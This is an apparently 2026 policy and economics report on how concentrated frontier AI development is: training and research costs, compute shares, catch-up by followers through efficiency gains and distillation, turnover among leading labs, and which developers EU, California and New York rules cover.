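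Cloud providers are therefore best placed to stop a particular project at OpenAI or Anthropic, even though they outnumber the firms at any other step. Chip and memory makers are better placed to slow all developers, including Google and Meta. Neither approach could replace correcting the developers that own their own data centers, and both would need new laws to work reliably.

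## What keeps the number of leading developers small?

High costs are the main reason there are few leading developers. A developer must spend billions of dollars on research before it has a frontier model to sell, but serving one more customer costs little. The companies with the most customers can therefore best afford to build the next model.

### Why high fixed costs favor a few firms

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. Training is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Adapting the model to a field such as healthcare is a smaller fixed cost. Answering each request is a low variable cost. In 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. A developer with more users therefore has a lower fixed cost per user. A developer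 can also sell the same model for many purposes, from copyediting to checking computer code.

The cost of staying at the frontier limits how many developers the market can support. Suppose AI developers together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $15 billion a year to stay at the frontier. At most four can break even. If the required spending then triples to $45 billion while those earnings only double to $120 billion, the limit falls to two.

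Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that costs were rising fast enough to push the industry toward natural monopoly, unless the market grew just as quickly. The market has kept up with those costs. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, to an annual rate of $105 billion. The two companies' spending on compute has grown three- to fourfold a year. But a newcomer would have to win customers from two very large companies.

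Serving customers costs more for AI than for ordinary software. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on computing to serve users in 2025, when it expected revenue of $4.5 billion, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue. The ratio seems to have fallen a lot since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion serving customers. Its annualized revenue was $9 billion at the start of the year and $30 billion by the end of March, so it probably earned at least $10 billion over the six months. That would put serving costs at no more than about 30 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving much more for research.

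Until recently, investors paid for most of that research. Anthropic's projected loss for 2025 was $5.2 billion, more than its revenue. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was only $567 million, so customers now fund nearly all of its spending.

### What does a frontier model cost?

No leading developer publishes the cost of its current training runs. The best-known estimates are from 2023, including about $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Korinek and Vipra noted that such costs had been roughly tripling each year and could reach a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

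Final training runs have not become nearly that expensive. At threefold growth, a leading run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. OpenAI paid a little under $2 per H100e per hour in 2025, which allows a rough calculation of what known and suspected runs would cost:

| What the money buys | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A 10²⁶ FLOP run: 29,000 H100s for 100 days | $140 million |
| A run the size of Grok 4's: 146,000 H100s for 100 days | $700 million |
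| A run of the size some outsiders guess for Mythos: 200,000 H100s for three months | $900 million |
| Anthropic's research and development compute in 2025 | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic's compute other than for serving customers, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion |

The first three figures would be about 30% higher at 2026 rental prices. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so their final runs may have cost no more than Gemini Ultra's did three years earlier.

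The research that comes before the final training run is therefore a bigger obstacle for newcomers than the run itself, in both money and chips. Josh You (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Many companies can afford a $140 million training run, but very few can spend several billion dollars on experiments every six months with no guarantee of a competitive model.

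Someone rich enough can still enter the field. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the top three models on the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. Staying near the top proved harder. Inflection had raised money from Microsoft and Nvidia, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing helped cause that deal and similar ones at the startups Adept and Character.ai.

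### How large could the leaders' share of computing power become?

Greater spending has given OpenAI and Anthropic a growing share of the world's AI chips. In a May 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Josh You used a simple example to show how far this could go. Two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Their computing power quadruples every year, while the world total triples. Each year their share is therefore multiplied by 4/3, and after *t* years it is

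20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. Setting the world total at the start to 1 gives:

| Year | World total | Top two | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 3 | 27 | 12.8 | 47% |
| 4 | 81 | 51.2 | 63% |
| 5 | 243 | 204.8 | 84% |
| 6 | 729 | 819.2 | 112% |

The last row is impossible, since two developers can't use more chips than exist. In this example, they would be using all of them after about 5.6 years. From then on, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's.

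Leading developers could run out of room to grow sooner. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total AI computing power also grew at that rate, two developers growing fourfold a year would reach 100% of it in 3.4 years. All five leading developers, which start with a little under 40% of the total, would take about as long if the total kept tripling each year.

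Once the leaders have used up the room, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to build chips and data centers much faster. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to roughly triple each year (4/1.3). From You's suggested starting point of about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of the world's current economic output. Such growth is feasible, in You's view, only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

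Flat spending would slow the leading developers but not stop them. The stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers can train better models on the computing power they already have.

The example is also unlikely to happen in full. Other companies have long contracts for many of the chips, and OpenAI's own forecasts imply somewhat slower growth in its data-center capacity through 2027 than in the previous two years. Even if the top two did reach 84%, the computing power outside the top two would rise 48-fold, from 0.8 to 38.2 in the table. Far more developers than at the start could then build a dangerous model that needs a fixed amount of computing power, even though the leaders' share had quadrupled.

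### Capital, power, researchers and data

Few companies could pay for frontier data centers out of their own savings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, and OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

However, a developer can raise the money from lenders if a larger company shares the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building program when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go toward repaying the investors, and if it stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest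 portion backed by Broadcom, but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that backing.

The difference comes to $660 million a year on the $24 billion supported portion. This probably overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the supported investors also get their money back first. Still, a newcomer without a chip maker's backing would have to pay more to borrow, and might not find lenders at all. Capital is therefore a lower barrier for developers with powerful suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that similar arrangements, in which cloud companies take stakes in developers, tie promising developers to firms they might otherwise displace and make it harder for independent ones to compete.

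Even a company with enough money can't get a powered data center immediately, because a usable site needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment, which can take years to obtain. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for five sites for Anthropic, spread among several builders so that all five could be built at the same time. Chips are also scarce. The largest data-center companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that this still wouldn't meet demand. These shortages favor companies that signed contracts early.

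Few people can build frontier models, and training more takes years. Korinek and Vipra explain that these researchers want enough computing power to test their ideas and colleagues who are equally good, so newcomers have to pay extra to attract them. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, but this did not put it ahead. Researchers can also create new competitors by leaving, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

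Data from users is probably a weaker barrier than it was for social networks. A person gains little from other people using the same chatbot, whereas a social network is useless without them. Developers can learn from users' conversations, but Korinek and Vipra say this isn't the main source of improvement. If each additional conversation teaches a developer less than the last, a smaller company may even gain more from new users than a larger one. Private collections of data are a bigger advantage. Google has YouTube, and Meta has Facebook and Instagram, while more of the public web is now closed to newcomers. In one study that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs.

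### Does AI that speeds up research widen the lead?

A developer with the best AI system can use it to build the next one. If that makes its research faster than its rivals', it will pull further ahead and then have an even better research tool. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and consider it a form of increasing returns that earlier digital markets did not have. In the extreme case, one developer could end up with a monopoly, provided the AI gets better at research at least as fast as further progress gets harder.

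AI is doing more of the work of AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. But heavy use doesn't show how much faster the research is going. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the previous year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips as well. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which

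progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. It speeds up fourfold only if research compute quadruples too.

We can use the same formula to estimate roughly how much a better research tool widens a lead. Suppose the leader's private model makes its researchers four times as productive, while a slightly weaker public model makes a follower's researchers three times as productive. With equal staff and chips, the leader would progress only about 17% faster. Ten times as much research compute would make it 2.8 times as fast. By this estimate, automation widens the lead mostly when the leader also has far more chips or keeps a much better model to itself.

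The formula must be incomplete. OpenAI had 23 times as much research computing as Z.ai, which should have made its progress about four times as fast even if their staff were equally productive. Since Z.ai stayed within about half a year of the frontier, it must have gained a lot from other people's work.

There is no clear sign yet that automation is widening the public gap. The best Chinese models trailed the frontier by fewer months during 2026, although faster progress at the frontier would explain part of that. The score gap between the best open-weight and closed models was about as wide in December as it had been before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The gap could be larger if the leaders' unreleased models were counted. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report the share of their AI research that AI performs.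 If several developers did so, outsiders could check whether those with the most automation were pulling away from the others.

### Will the spending pay off?

High fixed costs keep competitors out only if the companies that pay them can earn the money back. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman (2026) doubts that AI companies will capture enough of the technology's benefits to cover their investments. By early November 2026, shares of the largest data-center companies had fallen 27% from their peak, and insurance against defaults on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. In June, Epoch AI projected that these companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

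Customers can also switch to a rival if its model is nearly as good. Economists call the extreme case Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of serving a customer. Korinek and Vipra thought the industry was close to this in 2024, after OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% in less than 18 months. Anthropic has since won enough customers to overtake the market leader. Its annualized revenue grew from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

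Switching makes any one leader's position less secure, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more leaders. If prices cover only the cost of serving customers, nobody earns back the cost of research, and the developers with the least money drop out. Strong price competition can therefore lead to concentration later. In the digital markets that Korinek and Vipra use as a comparison, many companies lost money for years before one or a few survivors took over.

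### What would a collapse in investment do?

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that an AI crash like past railroad crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the Panic of 1873, financiers bought up and reorganized bankrupt American railroads. According to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track by the early 1900s. Ownership also became more concentrated after crashes in electricity in the 1930s and telecommunications in the early 2000s.

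The companies most likely to survive an AI crash are those with other sources of income. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble* (2025), Andy Wu of Harvard Business School argued that the big technology companies were largely insulated from one. They are somewhat less insulated now that their spending has caught up with their cash flow, but Google and Meta could still fund AI research from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on AI revenue and have promised to buy huge amounts of computing power. If they ran out of money, Microsoft, Amazon or Google would be the obvious buyers, and the five leading developers could become three or four.

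Kshirsagar doubts that newcomers could benefit from buying the failed companies' equipment cheaply, the way later internet businesses benefited from fiber-optic cables laid before the telecommunications crash. Kshirsagar's reason is that AI chips are useful for only one to three years, whereas railroad track lasts for decades. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since chip designs typically stay in use for frontier training for nearly four years. The buildings and grid connections would last longer still. But servers make up about 60% of the total cost of owning an AI data center, so much of the investment would lose its value quickly.

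A crash would probably increase the number of leading developers only if several things happened together. Newcomers, rather than the surviving large companies, would have to get the cheap chips and powered sites. Regulators would have to block takeovers of struggling developers, including deals that hire away a company's staff without formally buying it. Better software would have to make older chips good enough for competitive research. Kshirsagar also suggests public computing facilities, rules that make it easier to combine different companies' services, and support for open-weight models, which would remain useful after their developers failed.

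Some of these measures would make it harder to correct the remaining developers. Korinek and Vipra favor more competition but accept that open model releases might have to stop if AI became dangerous enough. A crash that left only three American leaders might still leave more than three companies to correct. If it slowed American research more than Chinese research, Moonshot and other followers could catch up.

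## What lets other developers catch up, and is concentration falling?

Any given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach every year, which is the main reason developers with less money can follow the leaders. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms and data let developers get the same result with fewer calculations. For example, training a program to classify 93% of the pictures in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

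AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a gain of about 1.4-fold a year. Algorithms and data have improved faster, but estimates of the rate differ enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the much higher figure in its title. Ho and colleagues directly compared models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute and found yearly improvements from twofold to 400-fold, but they consider this method quite unreliable.

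The main problem is a lack of data, because developers keep training compute secret and tests soon become too easy. Some estimates also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, cites a criticism that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers up to nine times slower.

### Cheaper training helps rich and poor developers

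Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a level of capability that others have already reached. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, reach a higher level than before for the same money.

Suppose better chips and algorithms together quadruple training efficiency every year. A large developer spends $1 billion on each training run and a small one spends $10 million. A dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach today, so only the large developer can reach it.

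| Years from now | Cost of the capability | What $10 million buys, at today's prices | What $1 billion buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $250 million | $40 million | $4 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | $160 million | $16 billion |
| 3 | $16 million | $640 million | $64 billion |
| 4 | $4 million | $2.6 billion | $256 billion |

The small developer reaches the capability when 4ᵗ = 100, after about 3.3 years. By then the large developer can train a model that would cost $100 billion today, so it is still 3.3 years ahead. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the small developer would need two years.

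Pilz and colleagues conclude that the richest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that others will get them later. They want those developers and governments to use the time in between to test models and build defenses, but warn that defense may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers could have a lasting advantage.

In reality, the leaders' budgets are growing too. If a follower always has 1/*R* of the leader's compute and equally good methods, its lag in years is

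ln *R* / ln *g*

where *g* is the yearly growth factor of the leader's effective compute (actual compute multiplied by efficiency). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest models' training compute at about fivefold a year. With Epoch AI's tenfold guess for efficiency, *g* is 50, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 0.59 years, or seven months, behind.

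The calculated lag of seven months matches the average lag of Chinese models since 2023. The exact match is partly luck, because the plausible range for efficiency gives lags of five to 12 months. Still, the calculation shows that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power need not be years behind when the field is moving this fast.

The calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, which probably isn't true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. That is a very long extrapolation from small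 experiments, but if it is roughly right, the developers with the most compute gain the most from some of the best algorithms.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach a similar conclusion from 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but better methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold.

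However, their data ends in March 2025, and their compute formula leaves out much of the post-training that has since become important. In 2026, Anthropic produced leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so training compute alone no longer explains who leads.

### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* predicts that the leaders' performance advantage will shrink as well, because each further increase in compute improves a model less. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. A standard formula then gives each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

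loss = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

*C* is effective compute, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. The same assumptions also determine how many years the cheap model is behind:

| Year | Leader's spending | Gap in loss | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

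The gap in loss between the leader and the follower starts shrinking after about three years, even though the leader outspends the follower by more and more. But the follower takes longer and longer to match the leader's performance, because the leader moves through each level faster than the follower does. So even if cheap models converge with expensive ones, they may not reach a dangerous level of performance soon after the leaders do.

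The prediction also depends heavily on its assumptions. With an older version of the formula, the gap in loss would peak after about ten years instead of three. The formula describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, whereas leading developers increasingly train models through practice and on data that other models produce. A small difference in loss can also hide a difference in an important ability, such as arithmetic, that few passages of text require.

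*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same MIT group, shows that the answer depends on how one measures capability. It compares two software engineers. One wants a model to get jobs of a fixed length right, and will notice less difference between cheap and expensive models as both approach 100% success. The other wants to hand over ever longer jobs, and will keep getting more from the expensive model.

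They prove that the gap always disappears in the long run on measures with an upper limit. On most measures without an upper limit, it disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The length of task a model can complete grows much faster than that, so the leaders should stay ahead on that measure.

Both patterns could apply to dangerous abilities. A model may need only a certain level of skill to help a novice through the key steps of making a pathogen, and many developers could eventually reach that level. There is no obvious limit to how many targets a model can attack or how quickly, so the richest developers could keep an advantage. That advantage would help defenders only if the leaders used it for defense, and even then it might do little against a pathogen.

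### How knowledge spreads

Followers can save money by learning from the leaders' research, much of which used to be public. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They think improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Lambert says Silicon Valley researchers also trade technical secrets with friends after work, while Chinese developers share ideas more openly and build on one another's models.

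Learning that something is possible can help other developers a lot, even without the details. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, seven months after its release.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, argues that this kind of copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. The leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their work. A follower that learns a new technique still needs perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leaders keep improving. Staff also move to the leaders. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

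Distillation favors followers more clearly. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test. After training on R1's outputs, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold but doesn't make up for the whole tenfold gap.

A three- to fivefold saving equates to about three to five months under the lag formula above. If that is right, cutting followers off from the leaders' models would slow them noticeably but not stop them. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because models now improve more through their own practice than through imitation.

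### The distillation dispute

Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google has reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security.

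In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the accusation lacked evidence.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the general accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of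 the companies' development strategy.

Moonshot employee Randy Xia mocked Kratsios's claim, saying that Fable had come out on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). By scaling01's dates, though, Fable 5 had been public for five weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Xia's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's outputs, but Moonshot could still have used Fable for the last stages of training, or older Claude models earlier.

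According to 佘, Moonshot also replied that K3's improvement came mainly from its original architecture. Moonshot did introduce new technical methods, but a developer can combine a new architecture with data from someone else's model. Also, evidence that a company collected Claude's outputs doesn't show how much those outputs improved its models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak hacking scores fit the allegation of distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have had few examples of hacking to learn from. Z.ai's record doesn't fit this explanation well. The American agencies also accuse Z.ai of distillation, yet CAISI found its GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

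Moonshot's October release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that the company could still make a large improvement after Anthropic had tightened its defenses. But the company could have used outputs it already had, got around the defenses or learned from other developers' models. A better test would be a model that Moonshot trains from scratch under the tighter defenses, with a full account of where the data came from.

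### Who has reached or left the frontier since 2023?

The best-documented cases show a lot of movement:

| Developer | Earlier position | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained GPT-4, the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, released in March 2023 | Stayed: one of the top two in November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Had five models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 | Rose: the other of the top two in November 2026 |
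| Google | Trained the largest model of 2023 | Returned: seemed to fall behind, then released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Started in March 2023 and had a top-three model 17 months later | Fell back: trained the largest known models of 2025, but others lead in capability |
| Meta | Released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, at most about two months behind | Fell back: never released Llama 4 Behemoth |
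| Inflection | Slightly exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP | Absorbed: Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 |
| Mistral | Used as much compute as GPT-4 for Mistral Large 2 | Fell back: that was under 5% of Grok-3's compute |
| DeepSeek | About 4 months behind with R1 in January 2025 | Fell back: 8–9 months behind with V4 Pro in April 2026 |
| Moonshot | About 7 months behind in November 2025 | Rose: less than 2 months behind in October 2026 |
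| Amazon | No earlier model close to the frontier in these rankings | Entered: about 6 months behind with Ergo in December 2026 |
| Xiaomi | No earlier model close to the frontier in these rankings | Entered: strong results by October 2026, but no lag estimate |

Most of the turnover has been just behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capability index with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Developers with far less computing power have come close, but none has taken the overall lead.

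Developers that fall behind can recover, as Google did. Meta and SpaceXAI still have enormous computing power and could return to the frontier too. A change of strategy at one developer can also affect others, as Meta's retreat shows. Its Llama models used to be the leading open-weight models, but by early 2026 the most prominent ones came from China. Epoch AI notes that Meta then prepared to keep its next models closed, before saying it would "eventually" offer open versions.

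### Is concentration falling?

The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that have ever passed 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 in March 2023 | 12 in mid-2025 | Falling |
| Developers within a factor of ten of the largest run | At least 3 at the end of 2023 | About 5 in mid-2025 | No clear trend |
| Share of computing power used by the top five developers | Just under 30% at the end of 2024 | Just under 40% at the end of 2025 | Rising |
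| Lag of the best Chinese developer | 7 months on average since 2023 | 2–6 months in late 2026 | Falling recently, but no clear long-term trend |

The number of developers that have ever passed a fixed compute threshold can only rise, and cheaper compute makes further growth very likely. This is the most relevant trend if some fixed level of capability is dangerous, though 10²⁵ FLOP is only a rough proxy for that level.

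The count of developers with training runs close in size to the largest is the least certain. The 2023 figure includes only Google, OpenAI and Inflection, and may leave out others. There is no good count since mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning forecast a steady number because they assume that concentration won't change much.

Concentration has increased most clearly in computing power, and it probably kept increasing in 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while compute spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic had grown faster, although high short-term prices inflated Anthropic's spending. Among the five leading developers, computing power was split about as evenly at the end of 2025 as a year earlier.

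The lag has narrowed for the best Chinese releases of 2026, but it has narrowed before and then widened again. The lag of open-weight models shows no clear trend either. In February 2026, Lambert thought it was holding steady at around six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of how well models understand photos of furniture assembly.

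Even if the lag stays the same, the gap in ability can grow, because seven months of progress now adds more than twice as many points on Epoch AI's capability index as it did before reasoning models.

Control of computing power is therefore becoming more concentrated, while more developers are reaching any fixed level of capability. This spread of capability matters more for a danger that appears at a known level, but the concentration of computing power matters more when only the newest models pose the danger.

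### Which facts would decide the direction?

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possible futures for the AI market. They depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one:

| | Building a competitive model is cheap | Building a competitive model is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many companies catch up with the frontier | Brent Crude AI: a few very rich companies sell similar models |
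| **Models differ** | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in different fields | Big AI: each generation needs more money, chips and private data |

Late 2026 looks most like Big AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. Yet Anthropic's annualized AI revenue in September was about 65 times Moonshot's, so customers don't treat the two companies' products as interchangeable. Moonshot's lower prices explain part of the revenue gap, and many Western companies may be unwilling to use a Chinese model whatever its quality. If many customers switched to cheaper models, that would be better evidence that the products are interchangeable than another close test score.

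Research budgets would show whether entry is getting cheaper. If followers can keep getting close to the frontier for a few hundred million dollars a year, as Z.ai did, the market could move toward Generic AI. But the huge sums Chinese startups raised in 2026 may suggest that followers will soon need billions, in which case only a few will be able to continue.

Specialization would be harder to spot from general rankings. In September, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, but both came from companies that lead overall. A small developer that beat them in biology or hacking would be a much stronger sign of Specialized Frontiers. Such a developer could also pose a serious danger without appearing on any list of leading developers.

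Gahntz expects cloud providers and chip makers to do well in all four futures. A few companies could therefore still control the hardware even if the number of developers near the frontier grew.

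## Which developers do current rules and slowdown proposals cover?

A rule aimed at the leading developers has to define who they are, but the leaders change faster than most laws. The main laws in Europe, California and New York define them mostly by training compute. These laws require risk assessments and disclosures but don't limit how fast a developer may advance. The slowdown proposals of 2026 would go further, but they come mainly from the leading American companies and largely leave Chinese developers to be dealt with through diplomacy and export controls.

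### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has that risk. The Act has no revenue test. Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is equally capable. The duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start fining developers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

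Twelve developers had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, but the EU AI Act doesn't necessarily apply to all of them. Kumar and Manning point out that it excludes models offered only outside the EU, such as in China. They also think it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. The Act can also apply to companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't count.

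The Act applies to Chinese developers if Europeans can use their models. It relaxes some paperwork for models with published weights, but not if they pose systemic risk. The larger gap in coverage is that some strong models fall below the compute threshold. Kimi K2 Thinking was almost as capable as Grok 4, but Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with less than half of the threshold. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but it would have to notice the model and justify the designation. It also has less leverage over a startup with little business in Europe than over Google or Alibaba.

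Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act and must show compliance in some other way. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories in August 2025.

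### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue.

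New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also counted some models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's more closely, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

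Both laws have survived federal opposition so far. In late 2025, President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states continued anyway (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge the law in court, or Congress can override it.

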